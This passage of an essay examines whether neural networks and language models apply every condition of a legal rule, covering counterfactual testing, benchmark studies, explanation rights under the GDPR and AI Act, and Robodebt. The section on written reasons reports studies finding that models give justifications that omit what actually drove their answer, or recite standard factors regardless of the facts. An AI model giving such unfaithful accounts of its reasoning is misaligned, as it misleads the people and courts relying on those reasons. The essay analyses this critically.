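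Large language models have not clearly improved matters. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on Article 10 cases published from April 2025 onwards, because they had found that models remember older, much-discussed cases. Of the 22 cases they scored, the model decided 17 or 18 correctly, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. The model had some help, since it received the Court's account of the facts and a list of the precedents the Court went on to cite.

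The study included only five cases that ended without a violation, too few to distinguish a mediocre predictor from a good one, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Its results are still a reason to distrust higher scores on old cases. An accuracy of 75% or 80% also hides an ignored condition, but differently from the 99% of the benefit networks. A classifier with the lower accuracy clearly makes errors, but those due to a missing condition are hard to distinguish from the rest.

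### Reciting a condition and using it

The benefit networks missed the age condition because age alone decided few of their training cases. A language model can instead be given the statute in its instructions, where the age condition takes up as much space as the others, however rarely claimants fail to meet it. This cause of failure returns only if someone trains the model further on decided cases.

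A language model also writes out reasons, so it can fail in a way that a benefit network could not. Asked about the 40-year-old woman who meets the other five conditions, it might list all six, state that the pension age for women is 60, and still approve her. It might also refuse her because of her age without mentioning age in its reasons. The written reasons and the decision therefore need separate checks.

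Raina and colleagues had three senior law students check whether each of GPT-5.4's answers covered the four steps of an Article 10 analysis (interference, basis in law, legitimate aim and necessity). The steps were present 96% of the time even when the instructions did not mention them, and almost always when they did. With an expert's step-by-step guide, the students' average rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the number of correct predictions fell from 18 to 17. So the higher-rated reasons did not bring better decisions, although a difference of one case proves nothing by itself.

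The written assessment also does not record how GPT-5.4 reached its answer. The model averaged between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, and OpenAI does not disclose that reasoning.

The direct way to find out whether a condition matters is to change the fact it depends on and ask again. Because language models also react to changes that should make no difference, the test needs a comparison:

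$$\text{effect of the condition} = D - N$$

D is the share of answers that change when the decisive fact changes, and N is the share that change after an irrelevant edit, such as a new name or a reworded sentence. A model that uses the condition perfectly has a D of 100% and an N of zero, while D and N are about equal for a model that ignores it, even if both are high.

### Changing the facts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *Which Changes Matter?*. They wrote 8,000 short variations on Chinese criminal cases and asked GPT-5.2 to name the statutes that applied. Some edits changed a legally decisive fact, such as the amount stolen or whether the accused acted intentionally or in self-defence. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer when it should have. By their definition of the score, this means it kept its answer in about a quarter of the cases where the law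 required a different one.

They also built LexGuard, a hybrid of the kind discussed for the welfare benefit. Language models acting as prosecutor and defender extract facts and propose statutes, and a logic program checks whether the facts satisfy each statute's written conditions. With LexGuard, the same score rose to 0.84.

Both figures are hard to interpret, because a changed answer counts even if the new answer is wrong. The models' answers were also very unstable. In a separate experiment with edits that should have had no effect, GPT-5.2 kept the same answer only 6% of the time, and LexGuard 26%. Those edits included deliberate attempts to mislead the model, so GPT-5.2's 94% rate of changed answers is not a fair value for N. But a model that changes its answer this readily will sometimes change it for the wrong reason after a decisive edit. Chen and colleagues also pool the results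 for all kinds of decisive fact, so a model could ignore self-defence completely and still have a respectable average.

### Changing the law

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven freely downloadable models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the facts of a case and asked whether a particular legal provision applied or had been violated. Then they kept the facts the same and asked about an unrelated provision. For example, a model might first decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated his right to private life, and then whether they violated the ban on torture. The instructions required the model to name the provision it relied on.

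The models named the right provision in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less often.

| Source of the cases | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Private life to torture | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation to another | 43% to 50% |
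| US precedents | Name of the cited case to "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

Most of these percentages do not prove that the models ignored the law. A state may have violated neither provision, so "no violation" would be correct for both. In the last row, the text around the case name still contained the legal point, so a good lawyer would usually give the same answer.

The results for the confidentiality agreements are easier to interpret. In 12 of the 30 pairs, the correct answers differed, so a model that applied the stated obligation had to change its verdict. The models did so in 50% to 67% of these pairs and got at least one answer wrong in the remaining four to six. Subtracting these changes from the overall figures suggests that the models also changed their verdict in roughly 28% to 50% of the other 18 pairs, where the correct answer stayed the same. They therefore changed their verdict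 not much more often when the correct answer changed than when it didn't. Twelve pairs per model is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the models do not reliably apply the clause they cite.

For the human rights cases, Sadhu and colleagues measured ordinary instability by rewording the question without changing its meaning. The rewording changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts, between a third and a half as many as changing the provision did. Changing the provision affected the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, no more than the smaller ones on the human rights cases, but more than any of them on the Supreme Court cases. All seven models are much less capable than the best commercial models, so the percentages may not apply to those.

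The test also differs from a dedicated test set in that it shows whether the verdict depends on which provision the question mentions, but not whether the model checks every requirement within that provision. A model could pass by associating letters with privacy rather than torture, and still ignore whether the law allowed the staff to read them.

### Do the written reasons drive the answer?

Sadhu and colleagues review research that gives little reason to assume that a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models can justify an answer without mentioning the hint in the question that led to it. In a 2026 study of twelve models, Somov and colleagues altered an intermediate result and had the model continue from there, but the final answer often stayed the same.

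*FACET*, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Jambula, changes facts in American tort cases and checks whether the factors that models credit change accordingly. According to a summary by Sadhu and colleagues, moderately standard factors did change, but the most standard ones did not. This may be because the models keep naming the textbook factors whatever the facts are. That would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on the written reasons, since readers most expect to see those factors.

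Researchers can also estimate which facts a model responds to from many decisions, without using the written reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) recorded 45 yes/no cues, such as delay or lack of a lawyer, in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial, and compared how strongly these cues influenced the Court and each of ten language models. On a scale where 1 means the same relative weights as the Court, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.84, GPT-5.4 scored 0.82, and GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.21. Neither price nor general benchmark results predicted how the models ranked.

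A model can score high here while ignoring a condition, because one cue out of 45 has little effect on the total. The estimate of the Court's own weights is also rough. Given one case with a violation and one without, a model that used those weights would rank the case with the violation higher only about 71% of the time.

### A witness whom the model mentions and then ignores

The clearest example of a language model reciting a condition without using it comes from an artificial puzzle. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) wrote stories about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. The rule is to believe a witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. In one story, Alice says that the train is late. Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is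 lying. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but nobody accuses Bob of lying, so Alice should not be believed.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, wrongly concluded that the train was late. It mentioned Bob's testimony, but then followed the argument from Dan to Charlie to Alice. When given the same four statements in reverse order, it took Bob's testimony into account and answered correctly.

These puzzles have the same logical form as the welfare benefit. Alice should be believed only if every accusation against her fails, so the failure of each accusation is a condition, and the one for Bob's accusation isn't met. The full test had 2,540 puzzles, with up to 15 witnesses and branching accusations. The right answer was "no" in 91% of them, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than all six models evaluated on the full test. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 87%, and GPT-4o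 scored 52%.

In puzzles with 15 witnesses, the two best models did fairly well when all the accusations formed a single chain. Their scores fell when the accusations split into a few separate chains and rose again when there were many chains. Steging and colleagues suggest that many short chains are easier to follow. Another possible explanation, based on the multi-failure data, is that when there are many accusations against Alice, several are likely to stand, so a model that overlooks one can still get the right answer from the rest. Sorting the results by the number of accusations that stand would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report this.

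OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model built for longer reasoning, got 22 wrong out of 262 of the harder puzzles, and in all 22 it wrongly accepted the first witness's statement. It got all 75 puzzles with simple chains of accusations right. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier and are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### The test that is missing

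No published study seems to have tested a current language model, or a classifier trained on real judgments, on a legal rule with several strict conditions, changed the facts so that exactly one condition fails, and reported the results for each condition. It is therefore unknown how often either kind of system ignores a legal condition.

The experiment would be cheap to run on language models. A tester could write 60 claims for each of the six benefit conditions, each failing on that condition alone, for a total of 360. If a model refused all 60 claimants who were too young, the tester could be 95% confident that it wrongly approves fewer than 5% of such claims. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard, which calls a language model ten times per case, costs about eight cents per case. Even at that price, the 360 claims would cost about $30. The tester would also need the matching eligible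 claims, some irrelevant edits to measure N, and a reader to check whether each answer mentions the failed condition.

A current model would probably pass the test if the instructions stated the rule and listed the twelve relevant facts. A harder and more useful test would scatter those facts through a long file of letters and forms and leave the rule out of the instructions.

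## What the law requires of reasons, and who bears the errors

A network that ignores a condition treats it as met in every case. When a benefit is due only if all the conditions hold, the only mistake this can cause is paying people who don't qualify. The Dutch tort-law networks had the same fault, but their conditions create a duty to pay for damage. Ignoring imputability therefore made some people liable who should not have been, but never cleared anyone who should have been liable.

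The direction of the errors depends on where the ignored item sits in the rule.

| Ignored item | Errors it causes | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A condition for a benefit | Wrongful grants | The public purse |
| A condition for a debt or liability | Wrongful demands | The person who has to pay |
| A condition the state must meet to justify restricting speech | Missed violations | The person whose speech the state restricted |
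| One of several alternative grounds for a benefit | Wrongful refusals | People who qualify on that ground alone |

The network in the last row never treats the ground as met, whereas those in the other rows always do. The table describes networks with no other fault, but real networks make other mistakes. For example, the retrained welfare networks refused some eligible claimants.

A wrongful grant can still hurt the person who receives it. In the United Kingdom, the government can reclaim overpaid Universal Credit even when the overpayment was its own mistake. A claimant who received £20 a week too much for two years could have to repay £2,080 that she had already spent.

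### Who is affected

When a network ignores a required legal condition, all the resulting errors affect people whose cases depend on that condition, and these people can be much more common in one group than in another.

Suppose an office uses a network to decide who must repay a benefit. By law, a person owes the money only if she could have known that the payment was too high. The network ignores this condition but applies the others correctly. Suppose also that 1,000 of its 10,000 cases concern people with irregular working hours. Their payments change every fortnight, so they often can't tell when one is too high.

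| | Regular hours | Irregular hours | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Rightly told to repay | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly told to repay | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Share of demands that are wrong | 2.4% | 21.6% | 4.8% |

People with irregular hours make up a tenth of the cases and more than half of the errors. More than one in five of the demands they receive are wrong. This can happen even if the network has no information about anyone's working hours, because the condition it ignores decides more of the cases in this group. A network that made half as many errors in both groups would be 99.5% accurate, but people with irregular hours would still be eleven times as likely as others to have their cases decided wrongly.

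Officials who made mistakes at random in 1% of cases would be as accurate as the first network. They would misjudge about ten of the 1,000 people with irregular hours, some in the person's favour. A second official would correct most of those mistakes on review, whereas running the network again on the same facts gives the same answer.

### When a correct decision is not enough

A network that ignores age correctly grants the benefit to the 84-year-old woman who meets all six conditions. But courts in many countries can set aside a decision if the decision-maker failed to consider something the statute required them to consider. The High Court of Australia set out this ground in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), and added that a court need not intervene if the factor was too minor to have affected the decision. In England, the Senior Courts Act requires judges to refuse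 a remedy, with narrow exceptions, if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

Her benefit is therefore safe, since checking her age would not have changed the decision. But if the office uses the network for every claim, it has stopped checking age, which the statute requires it to check, and its correct decisions are no defence when a wrong one reaches a court.

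Many legal systems also require public bodies to give reasons. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, imposes this duty on the Union's own administration. Reasons let a person decide whether to challenge a decision and let a court review it.

An official could write good reasons for approving the 84-year-old by going through the six conditions and noting that she meets each one. Those reasons would justify the decision without describing how the network reached it. An official writing reasons for approving the 40-year-old would have to stop at the first condition, which the 40-year-old does not meet. Writing reasons condition by condition therefore checks each case, but it takes up the official's time.

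The check is much weaker if a program also writes the reasons. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, criticises systems that produce legal reasoning alongside a predicted outcome. Researchers often score that reasoning by how many words it shares with a reference text, but rarely test whether it is legally sound. She warns that the results may be "persuasive but legally empty".

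### The General Data Protection Regulation

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, deal with automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A decision about a statutory benefit would normally come under the exception for decisions authorised by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

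A list of important features would not satisfy Article 22, which is about human review. A reviewer would notice an ignored condition by checking each legal condition, but not by checking only whether the network's output looked plausible.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The leading ruling on it is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

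The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The firm also had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to her.

A list of important features, much like the statement that the data had equal weight, shows how much each fact counted but not what the system did with it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty as explaining which data the firm used and how it used them. On that reading, a list alone would probably not be enough. A condition can also score high when the network fails to enforce it, so a list could mislead the person it was meant to inform.

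The Court suggested that a national court could accept a more useful kind of explanation, one that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, a network might hold a man liable for damage that was not his fault. If the operator changes the entry for fault and the network still finds him liable, the explanation should show that fault made no difference. This is in effect a dedicated test on a single case. It works only if the operator tries that change, and the ruling doesn't say which changes an explanation must cover.

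An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the firm also hand over a list of scores produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after the woman's own. Comparing many cases is a good way to find an ignored condition, because it can reveal a pattern that no single file would show. But such a list contains other people's data. The Court held that if a firm considers information protected, as third-party data or as a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A regulator is therefore better placed than a claimant to discover that a network never uses a condition.

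The right to an explanation also depends on someone asking for one. A person wrongly told to pay has good reason to ask, but a 40-year-old wrongly granted a pensioner's benefit does not. In such cases, the right will hardly ever expose the fault until the office tries to recover the money.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. It can apply even if a human makes the final decision, which takes it further than Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* quotes the provision, under which the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of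 the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* summary notes that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

A list of important features, with a description of how the office used the network, is more likely to satisfy this article than to satisfy the GDPR, because "main elements" could plausibly mean the facts that counted most. A condition that the network ignored is not an element of its decision, so the list would omit it, and only a reader who knew the statute would notice. The right is also limited to people who believe the decision has harmed them.

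Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies now. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, apart from the exceptions in *Article 113*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. The postponement does not include Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX.

Its practical effect is much less certain. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, and so have the accuracy requirements, which seem more likely than a right to an explanation to lead an office to test for a missing condition. The same regulation amended Article 111, under which the Act now applies to high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August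 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, the amended article could leave a claimant without the Article 86 right against a benefits system installed today, possibly for almost four years. Courts will have to settle whether that reading is correct.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system left out a fact that the law requires, though it was a fixed calculation rather than a neural network.

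By law, the benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The program compared the income people reported with totals from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or similar evidence, the program spread the tax-office total evenly over the period it covered, which was often a whole year. It then calculated a debt as if the person had earned that average every fortnight.

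A simplified benefit shows the effect. Suppose it pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims for the remaining 13 fortnights with no income. She is entitled to 13 × $500 = $6,500. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by $450. The program concludes that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight and demands

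$$13 \times \$450 = \$5{,}850$$

although she owes nothing. For a man who earned $1,000 in every fortnight, averaging gives the correct answer. The errors thus fell on people whose income varied, such as students and casual workers. Unlike a purely ignored condition, averaging can also err in a person's favour. If someone earned the whole $26,000 while claiming and reported none of it, the program would understate his debt by $650.

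In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court of Australia case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt calculated this way was not valid. When the same court approved a settlement with other claimants in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the legislation.

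That last finding limits the comparison with neural networks. Nobody needed a special test to discover what Robodebt left out, because its designers had chosen the calculation and people inside the government had questioned it. This transparency didn't prevent the harm. Like a network that ignores a required condition, though, Robodebt repeated the same error in every case of the same kind, and individuals had to prove the missing fact themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

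### Outcomes or reasons

Bench-Capon contrasted law with image and speech recognition, where a correct answer is enough. He wrote that in law "the performance must also be justified". Verheij (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial intelligence as law* that AI should meet the law's own requirements, including explanations that justify a decision.

A network's 99% accuracy is not a sufficient reason to let it decide claims, because accuracy doesn't show that any particular decision has a legal basis. The office could use the network to sort claims or flag doubtful ones, but an official would still have to check each condition and be able to defend the result.

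The opposing view is that tested outcomes matter most, because human reasons are less informative than they look. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in 1929 that he reached his decisions by hunch and worked out the legal justification afterwards. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that well-tested accuracy can be worth more than an explanation in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

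One argument for using the network is that it could make fewer mistakes than officials do. If officials decide 20% of claims wrongly, a rate that Možina and colleagues cite as one that may be too low, they make 2,000 mistakes in 10,000 claims. A network with 99% accuracy on those claims would make 100. Rejecting it because it can't give reasons would mean 1,900 more wrong decisions. On this view, the office should use the network, provided that it is as accurate for the people who actually apply.

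A consistent supporter of the outcome view must consider more than the overall figure, though. The 100 wrongful demands for repayment are outcomes too, and so is the concentration of errors among people with irregular hours. Dedicated test sets also measure outcomes, and the original welfare networks fail them. Both views therefore count against letting such a network decide claims on its own without repair. They differ on a network that passes a test for every condition but can't give reasons for its decisions. Supporters of the outcome view would accept it, while on Bench-Capon's view somebody would still have to justify each decision.

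Reasons still have value even if a judge decides by hunch, as Hutcheson admitted doing, and writes them afterwards. Other people can compare them with the statute and the evidence, and an appeal court can overturn a decision that the reasons don't support. A judge who can't justify a hunch may also abandon it.

Reasons matter most when the correct outcome is in dispute. Verheij describes a 1967 Dutch Supreme Court case about a sign on a tower that read "The Netherlands disarm". The court accepted that the sign could be considered to breach a provincial landscape regulation, but held that the regulation was not binding because it conflicted with freedom of speech. A network trained on earlier landscape cases would probably have classified the sign as an offence, and that answer would have counted as correct on a test set built from those cases. Nobody could have tested for the right outcome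 beforehand, because the court established it by argument. Few claims for a benefit with six fixed conditions involve this kind of dispute, so testing their outcomes condition by condition provides much of what Bench-Capon wanted.
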